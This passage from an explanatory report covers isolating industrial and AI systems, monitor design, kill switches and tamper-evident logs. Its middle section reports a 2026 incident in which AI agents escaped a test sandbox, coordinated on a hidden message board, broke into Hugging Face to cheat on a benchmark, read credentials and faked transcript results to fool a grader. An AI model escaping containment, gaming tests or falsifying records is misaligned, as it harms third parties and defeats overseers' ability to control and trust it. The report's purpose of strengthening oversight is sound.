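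The first uses *routing tables*, which are routers' lists of the networks they can reach and the path to each. Staff inspect the tables on both sides of the cut. If a router in the pumping network still lists a path to the offices, a link may have survived, or someone may have left a fixed entry that would work again as soon as a cable was reconnected. Routers can also send every table change to an on-site logging server, which alerts staff to suspicious changes. Stray paths are easier to recognise if the company gives its vital and office networks clearly different address ranges.

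*Reachability tests* try to send messages between the vital network and the others. If a message gets through, the isolation has failed and the test program alerts staff. As with a missing heartbeat, the lack of an alert is ambiguous, because the isolation may be holding or the test program may have crashed. The program should therefore also try to contact a machine that it ought to reach on its own side of the cut. If that fails too, its failure to reach the other side is no evidence of isolation. Each side also needs its own way to alert people, because a test program in the offices cannot send an alarm across the cut.

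These tests cover only the paths that someone thought to try, so staff also monitor traffic at key points in the vital network. There they might notice messages to an unfamiliar address from a contractor's laptop connected to both the plant and a mobile network.

All three methods detect a breach only after it has opened. With a reachability test every five minutes, a suspect AI could use a restored link for almost five minutes before the alert, long enough to send out a large file or a harmful command. This delay is a strong argument for physically removing the cable. When announcing the joint guide, CISA (2026) also emphasised that physical isolation remains the most risk-effective solution.

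The equipment that enforces the isolation needs protection as well. If a company relies on software settings to keep networks apart, anyone who can log in to the routers can undo the isolation. The guide recommends a physically separate management network wherever possible, with its own ports on the routers and dedicated, secured computers for the staff who use it. It should be unreachable from less trusted networks. The management network also has to keep working when the main network fails, as the Facebook and Rogers outages showed.

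### One-way links

The Australian Signals Directorate acknowledges that running in isolation has several risks. Systems miss security updates, people outside can see less of what is happening, and staff carry data in and out on USB drives, which can bring in malicious software. The computers that scan those drives may also be out of date.

A *data diode*, a device that lets data through in only one direction, can restore some outside monitoring. One common design is an optical fibre with a light source at one end and only a light sensor at the other, so no stolen password or software fault can make it carry data backwards. If the diode is installed to carry data out of the plant, an outside team can receive the plant's readings but cannot send commands back through it.

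A badly deployed diode can disrupt the plant. Many network programs start with a *handshake*, in which the sender asks to connect and waits for an answer before sending any data. A diode blocks that answer, and the agency gives dropped handshakes as an example of how a diode can harm operations. For instance, a controller might send each reading to an outside monitoring log and wait for a receipt before its next step. The diode would block the receipt, so the controller could stall and stop the process.

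Engineers usually solve this with a relay on each side of the diode. The inner relay answers the plant's software immediately, then sends the data through the diode without waiting for a reply. The outer relay passes the data on to its destination. However, the plant's software gets a receipt even if the outer relay has failed and nobody outside is receiving anything.

If messages are numbered, the receiver can detect gaps but cannot request the missing messages, so the sender has to transmit several copies. If the link randomly loses one message in 1,000, sending three copies of each reduces the loss to one in a billion. Like redundant monitors, copies help much less when a single fault can affect all of them. For example, a ten-minute failure of the outer relay can lose all three copies unless the sender spaces them more than ten minutes apart.

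A diode that only lets data out of the plant also prevents an outside monitor from stopping anything. If an AI in a remote centre detects dangerous pressure, it can only alert a person, who has to phone the plant. The mechanism that stops the process therefore has to be inside the isolated network. CISA recommends a similar arrangement for everyday use, in which the plant pushes data out to an AI system instead of giving the AI permanent access that attackers could use to get in.

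### Three months without a vendor

The Australian Signals Directorate wants Australian operators to plan to isolate their vital systems for three months while maintaining critical services. CISA's target for American operators is looser. It wants them to plan for safe isolated operation "for weeks to months", according to Cybersecurity Dive. Hutchison told iTnews that a business might manage without its billing system for a week or two, but that three months would have serious effects, so the longer target makes companies plan properly. Three months is a planning target, not a forecast of how long an attack will last.

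According to TechInformed's *CISA tells critical infrastructure operators to plan for isolation*, isolation in CISA's initiative includes operating without reliable internet access, vendors or service providers. An AI monitor may need all three.

A monitor that sends its readings to a model in the cloud stops working at stage 3. Under the one-way dependency, any AI it supervises then has to stop too, even if that AI runs on site and is working properly. To keep both the monitor and the AI running, the operator needs a copy of the monitoring model inside the vital network, enough computing power to run it, spare parts and somebody who can restart it. The operator has to arrange this when buying the system. CISA warns that some OT devices now come with built-in AI that may need an internet connection, and advises buyers to ask vendors whether their products can run on the premises or without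 continuous access to the vendor's cloud.

A licence can stop a monitor that runs entirely on site. Suppose the licence lasts 90 days and the software renews it over the internet every 30 days. That appears to cover three months, but if the isolation begins just before a renewal, only 60 days remain. To be sure of 90 days, the operator needs

licence period − renewal interval ≥ 90 days

so a licence with monthly renewals has to last at least 120 days. The same sum applies to certificates. The contract should also specify what happens on expiry. A monitor that shows a warning and keeps working is much safer than one that shuts down.

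A monitor keeps running without updates, but it can become less accurate. New attack signatures may matter less while the plant is offline, though USB drives can still carry new malware. Changes in the plant itself may be a greater problem. In isolation it may run at reduced output, with people doing by hand what software used to do, and the monitor's training data may not include such conditions.

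Suppose a monitor checks 500 sensor signals once a minute, or 720,000 readings a day, and wrongly flags one reading in 100,000. That produces about seven false alarms a day. If unfamiliar conditions make errors ten times as frequent, the number rises to 72, or one every 20 minutes. Operators, who already have extra manual work during isolation, may start ignoring the monitor. They can reduce this risk by recording data during isolation drills and using it to adjust the monitor before a real cutoff. Fixed limits on pressure and temperature should stay in place regardless, because they need neither training data nor updates.

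### Keeping a way around the AI

The 2025 principles are voluntary and start from the position that humans are responsible for physical safety, whatever tools they use. CISA and its partners advise that large language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" in operational technology, and that operators limit AI's active control of equipment unless a human is involved in the decisions.

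How a human can be involved depends on what the AI does. If it only recommends maintenance, engineers can put its recommendations through the plant's normal approval process. If it changes the control logic directly, problems can escalate before anyone notices. For such systems, the agencies suggest using safety thresholds, readings from other sensors or changes in the plant's state to determine when a human must step in.

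The agencies also advise operators to set thresholds for returning to non-AI systems, for example if the AI's output becomes too inaccurate or unsafe. Every process that uses AI needs a way to go back to conventional automation or manual control, and the plant's safety and incident plans should explain how to bypass or replace the AI. Operators should list the components that rely on the AI, which would have shown that the dashboard in the opening example did.

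The agencies recommend showing the AI monitoring tools within the operators' existing displays, so that staff have everything in one place. The previous example shows why the process readings on those displays must still reach the screen without passing through the AI.

### Proving that people can run the plant

Plans for bypassing an AI usually assume that people can take over, but their ability to do so may weaken without anyone noticing. While the AI chooses the settings and sorts the alarms, operators practise less, and new staff may never learn to run the plant without it. CISA and its partners warn that workers who rely heavily on AI may lose the manual skills they need when it fails. If the plant is isolated during an attack or a fault, operators can lose the AI when the plant is hardest to run.

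This may not be a serious problem everywhere. Where AI only adjusts the settings of an existing control system, that system keeps working when the AI is gone, so nobody has to turn hundreds of valves by hand. The agencies also warn only of what may happen, and give no measurements from plants that use AI. But operators would still have to choose safe settings and interpret unsorted alarms, and a plant that has used AI for five years may have few people who have done either recently.

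People are also a poor backup for some tasks. Sharma and Pursiainen (2026) argue in *Resilience Meets Autonomy* that full automation suits jobs such as balancing electrical loads within milliseconds, where humans are too slow. The backup for the fastest tasks therefore has to be a simpler machine, like the verified controller in the Simplex design. Sharma and Pursiainen want humans to approve high-consequence decisions and set the goals in a crisis, but note that stress, information overload and bias impair human judgement at such times. They call for simulation training and exercises, though their paper does not test them.

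For the other tasks, an operator can use drills to show that people can take over from the AI. The crew switches the AI off, keeps the independent safety system armed and runs the plant with ordinary tools. Before the drill, managers set a pass mark, such as stable operation within 30 minutes and no breach of a safety limit over the following 72 hours. Observers record how long the crew takes to stabilise the plant, what mistakes it makes and what information it lacks. The crew also needs clear authority to switch the AI off without waiting for the team that maintains it.

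The length of a drill matters because plants run in shifts. If a plant has five crews and holds one eight-hour drill a year, each crew practises once every five years. A 72-hour drill spans nine eight-hour shifts, so it can include most of the crews and several handovers.

A drill may reduce output, and an inexperienced crew could cause the accident that the drill is meant to prevent. To limit these risks, a plant can start on a simulator and then switch off the AI in one unit during a quiet period. Even a successful 72-hour drill covers only a thirtieth of a three-month isolation, so it would not reveal an expiring licence, exhausted staff or a shortage of chemicals. Engineers can look for expiry problems separately by setting the clocks forward on a test copy of the system.

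### Triton: intruders in the safety system

A plant's plan for isolation depends on the systems that keep running after the plant is cut off. In 2017, intruders attacked one of these at a refinery in Saudi Arabia. Their target was the refinery's *safety instrumented system*, a set of controllers that shut equipment down when conditions become dangerous, like the protection system on the storage tank described earlier. The intruders put malware on these controllers that became known as Triton.

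The first sign came in June, when a safety controller shut down part of the plant for no apparent reason. According to E&E News, specialists from the manufacturer tested the equipment on site and took the controller to a laboratory, but found nothing very unusual, and the plant restarted. On the evening of 4 August, two emergency shutdown systems took part of the plant offline, though engineers in the control room saw nothing wrong on their screens or on the plant floor. This time investigators found malware, which had compromised at least six controllers. The plant was down for more than a week.

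The Department of Justice's *Four Russian Government Employees Charged in Two Historical Hacking Campaigns* describes the charges against an employee of a Russian defence research institute. Prosecutors allege that he and others designed the malware to let the safety system operate unsafely while it appeared normal, and that a fault in the attack caused both emergency shutdowns. These are only allegations, but the FBI's *TRITON Malware Remains Threat to Global Critical Infrastructure Industrial Control Systems (ICS)* (2022) also attributes the August shutdown to bugs in the malware. The safety controllers worked as designed, detecting an anomaly and putting the plant into a safe state, but the anomaly occurred only because the attackers had made mistakes.

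The intruders had moved from the office network through the plant's operational technology (OT) to the safety system, so the safety system was not isolated from the networks whose failure it was supposed to survive. The FBI recommends always putting safety systems on isolated networks, using one-way gateways to send data to programs that need it, and controlling physical access to the equipment.

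Triton also shows a limit of the common-cause calculations. The beta factor comes from maintenance records, in which shared failures are accidents. An attacker disables the safety system on purpose, because it would otherwise prevent the damage, and engineers can't predict how often that will happen from records of corroded valves or faulty detectors. An AI agent trying to avoid a shutdown would have a similar reason to target its monitor.

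The lack of an explanation for the June shutdown was itself a warning. A safety controller that trips without a known cause may be broken, but someone may also have tampered with it. Before restarting, operators can compare the controller's software with a trusted offline copy and treat any difference as an attack until someone explains it. This slows restarts, and most unexplained trips will probably turn out to be ordinary faults.

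An intruder's software can remain in a plant after its connection is cut. E&E News reports that investigators at the refinery worried that isolating the plant could set off an attack by hidden code designed to activate as soon as the attackers lost their link. The Australian Signals Directorate therefore sets targets both for isolating vital systems and for rebuilding them completely and quickly. Rebuilding requires tested offline backups of software and settings, and spare equipment that staff can reach while the plant is cut off.

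According to the FBI, the intruders broke into a file server again after the August attack to collect information on the plant's response. If a company stores its isolation plan and drill results on the office network, an attacker can learn when the company will disconnect, which systems it will rely on afterwards and which crews struggled without the AI.

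## AI laboratories stopping their own agents in 2026

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped from an isolated test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. No human directed them. They were looking for a way to cheat on a cybersecurity test called ExploitGym, which asks an agent to break into a piece of software and retrieve a hidden code. The break-in started on 11 July, and OpenAI began stopping the agents on 19 July.

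According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), each agent worked in a *sandbox*, a virtual computer that was supposed to be cut off from the internet and other agents. But the sandboxes all fetched software from one internal server, and the agents used it as a message board and a route to the internet. OpenAI had also left out safeguards that it uses in its public products, so that it could measure the models' full ability. The test had 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved, some of which may be impossible. Agents mostly discussed these unsolved tasks on the message board, where they accounted for 93% of the tasks mentioned.

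### Warnings that did not lead to a stop

OpenAI had several chances to act earlier. In late May, an internal team saw an agent using a message board and reaching the internet without permission. On 27 June, a security tool raised an alert because agents were probing the internal network. In its technical report, OpenAI says responders traced the probing to an ExploitGym run and found agents using the server as a message board, but on-call staff advised that the run did not have to stop.

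On 4 July, the agents' activity crashed the server. OpenAI took it offline the next day, saved its storage, revoked the agents' credentials and built a replacement. Cyber evaluations resumed on 7 July, and just after midnight on 8 July agents reached the internet again through a different flaw. OpenAI had closed the known route but restarted the same kind of agents on the same tasks, so the agents still had a reason to look for another route. The leaders of the response did not know how significant the message board was, although responders had found it eight days before the server went offline.

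Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) concludes that the company missed several warnings and failed to act on them. In June, the alarm worked and staff found the cause within the company's own test, but they underestimated what it meant.

OpenAI also had monitors that read a model's *chain of thought*, the reasoning it writes out before it acts, but did not run them on these evaluations. It estimates that its current monitors would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in. This is plausible because many agents wrote openly about what they were doing, but OpenAI made the estimate already knowing what to look for. The alert of 27 June had reached staff two weeks before the break-in, so an alert from these monitors would have helped only if somebody had acted on it.

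### Stopping the agents and what they left behind

At 12:03 UTC on 19 July, the security tool flagged unusual account activity. Responders began stopping the ExploitGym runs at 17:37, more than five and a half hours later. In between, agents read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for the security tool's sensors. OpenAI does not report that the agents used these credentials. Using them might have let the agents interfere with the tool that had detected them. The one-way dependency therefore also applies to a monitor's credentials, which belong in a store that the monitored system cannot open.

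Some of what the agents had built could keep working after the agents themselves were stopped. In the first hours of 20 July, responders therefore removed 22 administrator accounts, shut down six sets of programs and disabled 311 storage areas that the agents had used for messages. They also blocked all runs of ExploitGym.

OpenAI then extended the stop from the test to the models. Most of the activity came from an unreleased research model, and some from GPT-5.6 Sol. By 23 July, OpenAI believed it had shut down all work involving the research model's family, and on 25 July it stopped all training and use of the model and its derivatives. On 29 July, staff found and shut down another saved version from the same family. A company can miss a little-used copy of its own model even during an organisation-wide search, so it needs a list of running copies before an emergency.

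In its account, OpenAI lists in detail what it turned off, but not which monitors stayed on. The security tool monitored accounts and networks from outside the agents, so stopping the agents should not have affected it. OpenAI kept the old server's storage, along with files the agents had left with an outside service. Those files included Hugging Face credentials, which helped OpenAI connect its own incident with the attack Hugging Face had disclosed on 16 July.

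### What investigators could reconstruct

Three outside researchers, two from METR and one from Redwood Research, spent six days at OpenAI working out what the agents had done. Both organisations study the risks of AI systems. In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) report that about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on the main message board. About 700 of the agents joined the attack.

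The researchers had about 1,300 transcripts, which they estimate cover a little over 90% of the agents' activity on the board from 7 to 13 July. Some of the rest was lost when the agents' virtual computers reset. The transcripts didn't include times for individual actions, so the researchers estimated them and checked their method against 20 exact times that OpenAI retrieved.

Some of the surviving record was false. In about 7% of the transcripts, an agent had faked the result of at least one action. The researchers found only small, obvious tests, but could not rule out subtler fakes. OpenAI states that none of the attempts it observed affected the logs that its graders and monitors see. The two accounts may refer to different logs, but neither makes this clear. The agents were mainly trying to deceive an automated grader, which they wrongly assumed would read their transcripts, but the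 same fakes could mislead a monitor that does read them.

Another weakness of the message board copy is that OpenAI made it on 20 July, a day after agents had gained administrator access to the computers that ran the board. Wijk and colleagues think it unlikely that agents altered it in any important way, but they had no transcripts from that day to check.

OpenAI had deactivated and encrypted the main research model, which strengthened its isolation but prevented the investigators from running it to test how it would behave in other circumstances. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* reports that METR wants outside experts to be able to run the models involved and analyse their training data. METR has counted 44 incidents in which agents from major developers acted against their users' intentions, escaped from tests or faked results.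 A sealed computer with no network link would let investigators run a deactivated model without returning it to service.

The investigators took no payment, though they used about $400,000 of free computing credits from OpenAI. Their agreement with OpenAI limited them to seven questions and excluded the effectiveness of the company's safeguards and its response. The evidence on what the agents did therefore has some independent support, but the account of the warnings and the stop comes only from OpenAI.

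### Pausing training and deciding when to restart

OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, published on 18 August 2026, attributes the company's slowdown to the July incident and to preliminary evidence that Astra, an upcoming model that had played no part in the incident, could carry out very serious cyberattacks. The pauses mostly concerned *reinforcement learning*, a form of training in which a model tries tasks and receives rewards for good results.

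| What OpenAI stopped | What carried on | Stated condition for restarting |
|---|---|---|
| Research runs in which frontier models could execute code or use tools with internet access | A more limited and secure way to run code, restored "fairly quickly" | A separate decision for each workload on whether it can safely resume |
| Reinforcement learning on the latest models intended for release, for two weeks | Work on security, monitoring and alignment | Better-protected research systems and wider monitoring |
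| The largest planned reinforcement learning run, until 28 August | Smaller training runs and evaluations | New safety and security requirements, and more evidence that the models behave as intended |

Restarting workloads one at a time is a clear improvement on early July, when OpenAI rebuilt one server and resumed its cyber evaluations within two days. OpenAI also moved safety research to the new systems first, so that this research could continue while other projects waited. But the posts give no numbers for the restart conditions, and OpenAI decided for itself when it had met them.

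Such evidence is hard to interpret. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) describes a test in which engineers gave models the hardest ExploitGym tasks in a simulation and watched whether they attacked the surrounding systems instead. GPT-5.6 Sol tried to in 56% of the tests and Astra in none, which is a large improvement. However, if a model misbehaves in none of n independent tests, its true rate of misbehaviour could still be as high as about 3/n, at a 95% confidence level. A hundred clean tests would be compatible with a rate of about 3%, or 30 agents in a group of 1,000. A real evaluation may also differ from the simulation in ways that affect the model's behaviour.

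It also matters who has the authority to stop a run. *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk*, the June 2026 hazard analysis mentioned earlier, combines AI developers' published safety frameworks with legal requirements to describe a typical developer. It found someone with the authority to expand the use of AI systems, but no named person or body with the authority to pause or restrict them. Developers may have assigned that authority internally, but outsiders cannot check. OpenAI has since promised clearer rules on who can stop a run and who can approve its restart.

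The same paper turns each hazard it identifies into a constraint. One hazard is that safeguards do not match what a model can do, so the corresponding constraint requires them to match or exceed the model's capabilities and autonomy at all times. OpenAI's July evaluations broke this constraint because they gave highly capable models fewer safeguards than OpenAI's products have. Testing a model's full ability may require removing some safeguards, but the sandbox and the monitors outside the model then have to be stronger to compensate.

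### When the monitor is also an AI model

OpenAI now requires monitoring whenever a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol uses tools in reinforcement learning or evaluations. On 7 August it extended the requirement to all tool use by Astra. Small classifiers read the model's internal activity at every *token* (a word or part of a word) and pass suspicious cases to larger AI systems, which examine the agent's reasoning and actions. If these systems find a likely breach of a critical security boundary, they page staff, who should pause the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alarm is false.

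OpenAI is also building a way to end evaluations automatically if nobody answers the page, and its long-term aim is automatic shutdown for all severe cases. It says its monitors for customers using Astra already stop suspicious activity without waiting for staff. ChatGPT users may then get a chance to review the action, but if a program is using Astra through OpenAI's API, OpenAI ends the task. OpenAI acknowledges that this will sometimes interrupt legitimate work. It does not say in its posts whether a run stops when its monitor fails, which also matters for the one-way dependency.

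An AI monitor can depend far more on the system it watches than a pressure gauge does. The classifiers are an extreme case because they read the model's internal activity, so they have no input once it stops. The 22 administrator accounts might still have worked after every agent stopped, and no classifier inside the model would have detected someone using them. OpenAI is adding sensors to its computers and expanding its monitoring of accounts and networks. Both can keep working when the model is off.

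The larger monitors need a lot of computing power. OpenAI estimates that monitoring adds roughly 20% to the computing power used by the systems it covers. If the monitors run on the same chips as the agents, turning off those chips stops both. A company that rents its agent and its monitor from one provider could also lose both at once. When OpenAI shut down a whole family of models in July, any monitor built on that family would have stopped too.

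The monitor may also share the agent's weaknesses. Wijk and colleagues had far too much text to read themselves, so they delegated most of the analysis to GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models that had taken part in the attack. It missed some of the tampering in the transcripts. The researchers attribute this mostly to the tampering's complexity, so it doesn't prove that a model overlooks its own tampering. But they also found the model's judgement much worse than a human researcher's, and they had trouble checking its work.

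An agent and a monitor built on the same model might also both be vulnerable to persuasion. In July, one agent hesitated to run unauthorised code on Hugging Face's systems, then went ahead after another agent posted "GO" on the message board.

The obvious remedy is a monitor built on a different model, from a different provider and on separate hardware. However, an outside provider's monitor usually cannot read the agent's internal activity, and the company would have to send it confidential data. A less capable monitor may also fail to understand what a more capable agent is doing. OpenAI expects AI models to do most security work soon, including defending against other models, so that its safeguards improve along with its agents. This is a reason to keep the company's own strong monitor and add a second, independent one. Simple limits, such as the cap on unverified payments described earlier,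 should also stay in place, since a persuasive message cannot override them.

### How much happens before a stop

Under the definition in *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk*, people have lost control if they can no longer constrain, check, reverse or halt what AI systems do soon enough to prevent serious harm. A laboratory can therefore succeed in stopping an agent but do so too late.

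Suppose an agent acts every 2 seconds and a monitor checks each action 30 seconds later. By the time the monitor stops the agent, it has taken 15 more actions. In general:

extra actions = number of agents × delay ÷ time per action

| Delay before the stop | One agent | 1,000 agents |
|---|---|---|
| 30 seconds | 15 | 15,000 |
| 30 minutes | 900 | 900,000 |
| 1 hour | 1,800 | 1.8 million |
| 5 hours 34 minutes | 10,020 | About 10 million |

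The one-hour row is OpenAI's new procedure at its slowest. The company aims to send an alert within 30 minutes of its monitors detecting a problem, and staff then have another 30 minutes to rule out a false alarm. The last row is the time between the alert of 19 July and the first stops. Real agents do not act at a steady 2-second pace, and most of their actions are harmless, but a single action can copy a password.

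The monitors described earlier that hold each action back avoid these extra actions. With a 30-second check, however, an agent that normally acts every 2 seconds would act every 32 seconds, 16 times more slowly. If the monitor held back only the riskiest 5% of actions, such as creating accounts or contacting new servers, the average would be

2 + 0.05 × 30 = 3.5 seconds

The agent would keep more than half its speed. The monitor would still check the other 95% afterwards, so this works only if the monitor can recognise a risky action before it happens.

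False alarms limit how quickly a monitor can stop agents without asking a person. A thousand agents each acting every 2 seconds take 43.2 million actions a day. If the monitor wrongly flags one action in a million, it raises about 43 false alarms a day. Pausing only the flagged agent each time would be a nuisance, but pausing all 1,000 would make them nearly useless. A reasonable compromise is to pause the flagged agent automatically and ask a person before pausing the others.

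That compromise fails if agents share what they find. In July, one agent found 14 working Hugging Face credentials and posted them on the message board. Stopping it a second later would not have prevented other agents from using them. Once a monitor detects agents communicating without permission, it has to stop the whole group. OpenAI is developing tools that can halt evaluations by task, type of agent or type of workload.

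### Stops at different levels

*AI Kill Switches* (Feldgoise, Chavez and Ji, 2026), a November article from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), explains that people can stop an AI system at many levels, from its software to the power supply. At each level the stop can be narrow or broad, such as disconnecting one chip or a whole data centre. Broader stops cause more disruption. They also tend to remove more of the monitoring, as the following table shows for five kinds of stop.

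| Stop | Monitors that should survive | Monitoring that may be lost |
|---|---|---|
| Process: end the agent's program | Sensors on the same computer, network monitors and separate AI monitors | Anything running inside the agent's program, and logs it had not yet saved |
| Credential: revoke the agent's passwords and keys | Every monitor with its own login | Monitors that use the agent's login |
| Network: disconnect the agent's computers | Local sensors and logs, and remote monitors with an out-of-band network | Cloud monitors and alarms that need the main network |
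| Chip: turn off the processors running the model | Monitors on other chips, and records stored elsewhere | AI monitors on the same chips, and classifiers that read the model's activity |
| Data centre: cut the power | Monitors at another site with their own power, and outside observers | Almost everything in the building |

The narrow stops preserve more monitoring but are easier to get around. An agent that has lost one password may have stolen another, and its program keeps running. Turning off the chips stops the model running on them, but not a copy elsewhere or a program that an agent has left on someone else's server. Responders can first save the logs to a separate system, then revoke credentials, and turn off chips or power only if the agents are still active. But if each step takes ten minutes, 1,000 agents can take 300,000 actions during each one. In a fast attack, it may be better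 to cut the network at once and lose some monitoring.

Feldgoise and colleagues point out that a developer may not control the switch needed to stop its agents. In July, the agents also worked from a customer's application on Modal, a cloud platform, and on Hugging Face's own servers. Wijk and colleagues found that the agents lost access to Hugging Face's systems on 13 July, the day Hugging Face says it cut them off, so Hugging Face had ended that part of the attack six days before OpenAI began stopping its agents. Companies that host each other's data therefore need to know how to reach each other's security teams.

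The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) published interim advice on 20 August while it prepares formal guidance. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Urges Stronger Controls for Agentic AI Systems*, organisations should be able to halt autonomous activity immediately, if necessary by restricting an agent's network access and its communication with the model. Cutting the link to the model stops new instructions from reaching the agent's computer but leaves the computer on, with its files and local logs intact for investigators. Programs the agent has already started may keep running, so the organisation also needs to cut the computer's other network connections.

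The NCSC also recommends running agents, supporting services and models separately where possible, naming the people responsible for each operation, and giving every agent its own identity with short-lived credentials. OpenAI had given many research workloads the same credential for the package server, so it could not have revoked one agent's access without affecting the others. It removed the shared credential from new workloads in early July.

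Short-lived credentials can also stop an agent when nobody is available to do it. In IT Brew's *Why an AI 'kill switch' is complicated*, Jim Sherlock of the security company ProCircular recommends credentials that expire, so that agents "don't operate in perpetuity". If only the monitor can renew them, they also enforce the one-way dependency. An agent acting every 2 seconds could take at most 450 more actions after its monitor failed if its credentials lasted 15 minutes, or 30 if they lasted one minute. With one-minute credentials, however, a brief fault in the renewal service would stop every agent.

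### Seeing and controlling an AI system

Japan's AI Safety Institute's *AI-IRS Approach Book for AI Incident Response* (2026) offers two criteria for judging whether an organisation is ready for such an incident. *Observability* is how far the organisation can monitor an AI system's internal state, data flows and reasons for its decisions in real time. *Controllability* is how far the organisation can limit the effects of the system's autonomous behaviour, ideally by stopping only the part that causes the problem.

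| | Can control | Cannot control |
|---|---|---|
| **Can observe** | The ideal, with quick containment and recovery | Staff recognise the problem but cannot intervene |
| **Cannot observe** | Staff can intervene but cannot find the cause, so they stop too much | The most dangerous case |

Good monitoring also makes a stop less disruptive, as shown in the lower left cell. If staff cannot tell which agents are causing harm, they have to stop all of them. OpenAI's pause after the incident partly fits this description, because the company stopped a wide range of research runs and then worked out which could safely resume.

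An organisation can move from one cell to another when it isolates its agents. Suppose a company can both observe and control its agents through one cloud service. If it disconnects that service to stop them, it can no longer observe the programs they left behind or command those programs to stop, so it moves from the upper left cell to the lower right. Staff can detect this during the disconnection drills described earlier if they rate both criteria again while the agents' model, network and credentials are off.

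The criteria measure what an organisation can do, which is only part of readiness. On 27 June, OpenAI's staff could see enough to trace the alert to an ExploitGym run, and they could have stopped that run. The AI Safety Institute's wider definition of readiness includes being able to judge the situation and explain the decision afterwards. A drill can test these abilities too, if it begins with an ambiguous alert and the person on call has to decide whether to stop the agents.

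## Records that survive the isolation and can be checked

The outside investigators of the July attack could not rule out that agents had altered the message board before OpenAI copied it. Any isolation raises the same doubt, because the AI, an intruder or an employee hiding a mistake may have changed the records. Cryptographers have worked since the 1990s on ways to make such changes detectable.

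### What the record has to contain

Suppose the operator of the chemical plant cuts off the AI at 14:02 and the reactor overheats at 14:20. Something the AI did before the cutoff may have caused the overheating, the cutoff itself may have caused it by removing the controller, or the crew may have made a mistake afterwards. To tell these apart, an investigator needs the following evidence, preferably from parts of the plant that do not rely on the AI.

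| Question | Evidence | Where to record it |
|---|---|---|
| What did the AI see and do? | Its inputs, its requests and their results | The gateway that passes on its commands |
| What did the monitor see? | Raw readings, alarms and verdicts | The monitoring layer |
| Who ordered the cut? | The person's name, the time and the reason | The control that carries out the order |
| When did it take effect? | The last command passed and the last valve movement | The relay and the valves' position sensors |
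| What happened afterwards? | Readings, manual actions and attempts to reconnect | The monitoring layer and the crew's log |

The log needs to show both when the operator ordered the isolation and when it took effect. If the operator gives the order at 14:02:10 and the relay opens at 14:02:14, the AI could still have moved a valve in those four seconds.

*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) recommends that developers also log an agent's reasoning, including the plans it rejected. This reasoning can help explain a mistake, but investigators can't assume it is accurate if they suspect the AI. *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (2026) adds permission checks, access to credentials and changes to the agent's memory to the list of what to log. It notes that most agents write to a simple log file, which a malicious tool can overwrite.

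### Linking each entry to the one before

A *hash function* turns data of any length into a short code, called a hash. SHA-256, a common hash function, produces a 32-byte hash. The same input always gives the same hash, even a small change to the input gives a completely different one, and nobody knows a practical way to find two inputs with the same hash.

In a *hash chain*, the computer calculates each hash from the new entry and the previous hash:

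new hash = H(previous hash, new entry)

SHA-256 is too laborious to work by hand, so this example uses a toy rule that multiplies the previous hash by 7, adds the new entry and keeps the last two digits. Each entry records how far the AI opened a valve, in per cent, and the chain starts from 0. Someone later changes the second entry from 85 to 35.

| Entry | True value | Stored hash | Altered value | Recalculated hash |
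|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| 2 | 85 | 25 | 35 | 75 |
| 3 | 30 | 05 | 30 | 55 |

The second entry no longer matches its stored hash. If the forger replaces the stored hashes as well, the last one becomes 55, and anyone who noted 05 beforehand can tell the log has changed. With the toy rule, the forger could also change the third entry to 80, which brings the last hash back to 05. SHA-256 prevents this in practice because nobody knows how to find an entry that produces a chosen hash.

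### Erasing the keys to the past

If nobody outside has noted a hash, an intruder who controls the computer can alter an entry and recalculate all the later hashes. Schneier and Kelsey (1998), in *Cryptographic Support for Secure Logs on Untrusted Machines*, proposed a defence for computers that are only occasionally in touch with a trusted one. They published it in a journal as *Secure Audit Logs to Support Computer Forensics* (1999). It works as follows:

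1. Before logging starts, the two computers share a secret key.
2. For each entry, the logging computer extends the hash chain and uses the current key to calculate an authentication code for the new hash. Nobody can produce this code without the key.
3. It hashes the key to make the next one.
4. It erases the old key.

An intruder who takes over after entry 1,000 finds only the key for entry 1,001. Because nobody can run a hash function backwards, the intruder cannot recover the earlier keys and forge codes for the first 1,000 entries. The trusted computer still has the original key, so it can recalculate every later key and check the whole log.

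Schneier and Kelsey point out that an intruder who arrives before the computer has erased a key can still rewrite that key's entry, which may be the one that records the break-in. A backup of the computer's memory can also preserve an old key. Anyone who holds the original key can forge entries as well as check them. In an email quoted in Travis H.'s *Interesting bit of a quote* (2006), Kelsey mentions a later version by Jason Holt that uses digital signatures. Signatures let an auditor check the log with a public key, which can't be used to forge entries.

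### Checking one entry among a million

To prove that an entry belongs to a hash chain, the logger has to supply a hash for every entry after it. In a log of one million entries, the proof averages half a million hashes, or 16 MB. Crosby and Wallach (2009), in *Efficient Data Structures for Tamper-Evident Logging*, shortened the proof by arranging the hashes in a tree.

The computer hashes every entry, then hashes the results in pairs, and repeats this until a single hash remains, the *root*. With four entries, an auditor who wants to check entry 3 needs the hash of entry 4 and the combined hash of entries 1 and 2. The auditor hashes entry 3, combines the result with the hash of entry 4, combines that with the hash of the other pair, and compares the outcome with the root. Each level of the tree adds one hash to the proof. Twenty levels can hold 2²⁰ = 1,048,576 entries, so for a million entries:

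proof = 20 hashes × 32 bytes = 640 bytes

In Crosby and Wallach's test on 80 million events, a proof took about 3 KB, compared with 800 MB for a chain. Their proofs were longer than this formula gives, partly because they included labels for searching the log. Certificate Transparency, a public system for logging website certificates, uses trees of this kind (Nordberg, 2014, *Auditable logs?*).

The logger can also prove that today's root covers yesterday's log unchanged, with new entries added at the end. Without that proof, it could go back to an earlier point in the log, write a different history from there and produce a valid root for it. It could also give different roots to different auditors, so they have to compare the roots they receive. Crosby and Wallach stress that a log is tamper-evident only if someone audits it. If the people running the logger know that nobody will check a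 root, they can change the entries it covers.

### What an intact log can leave out

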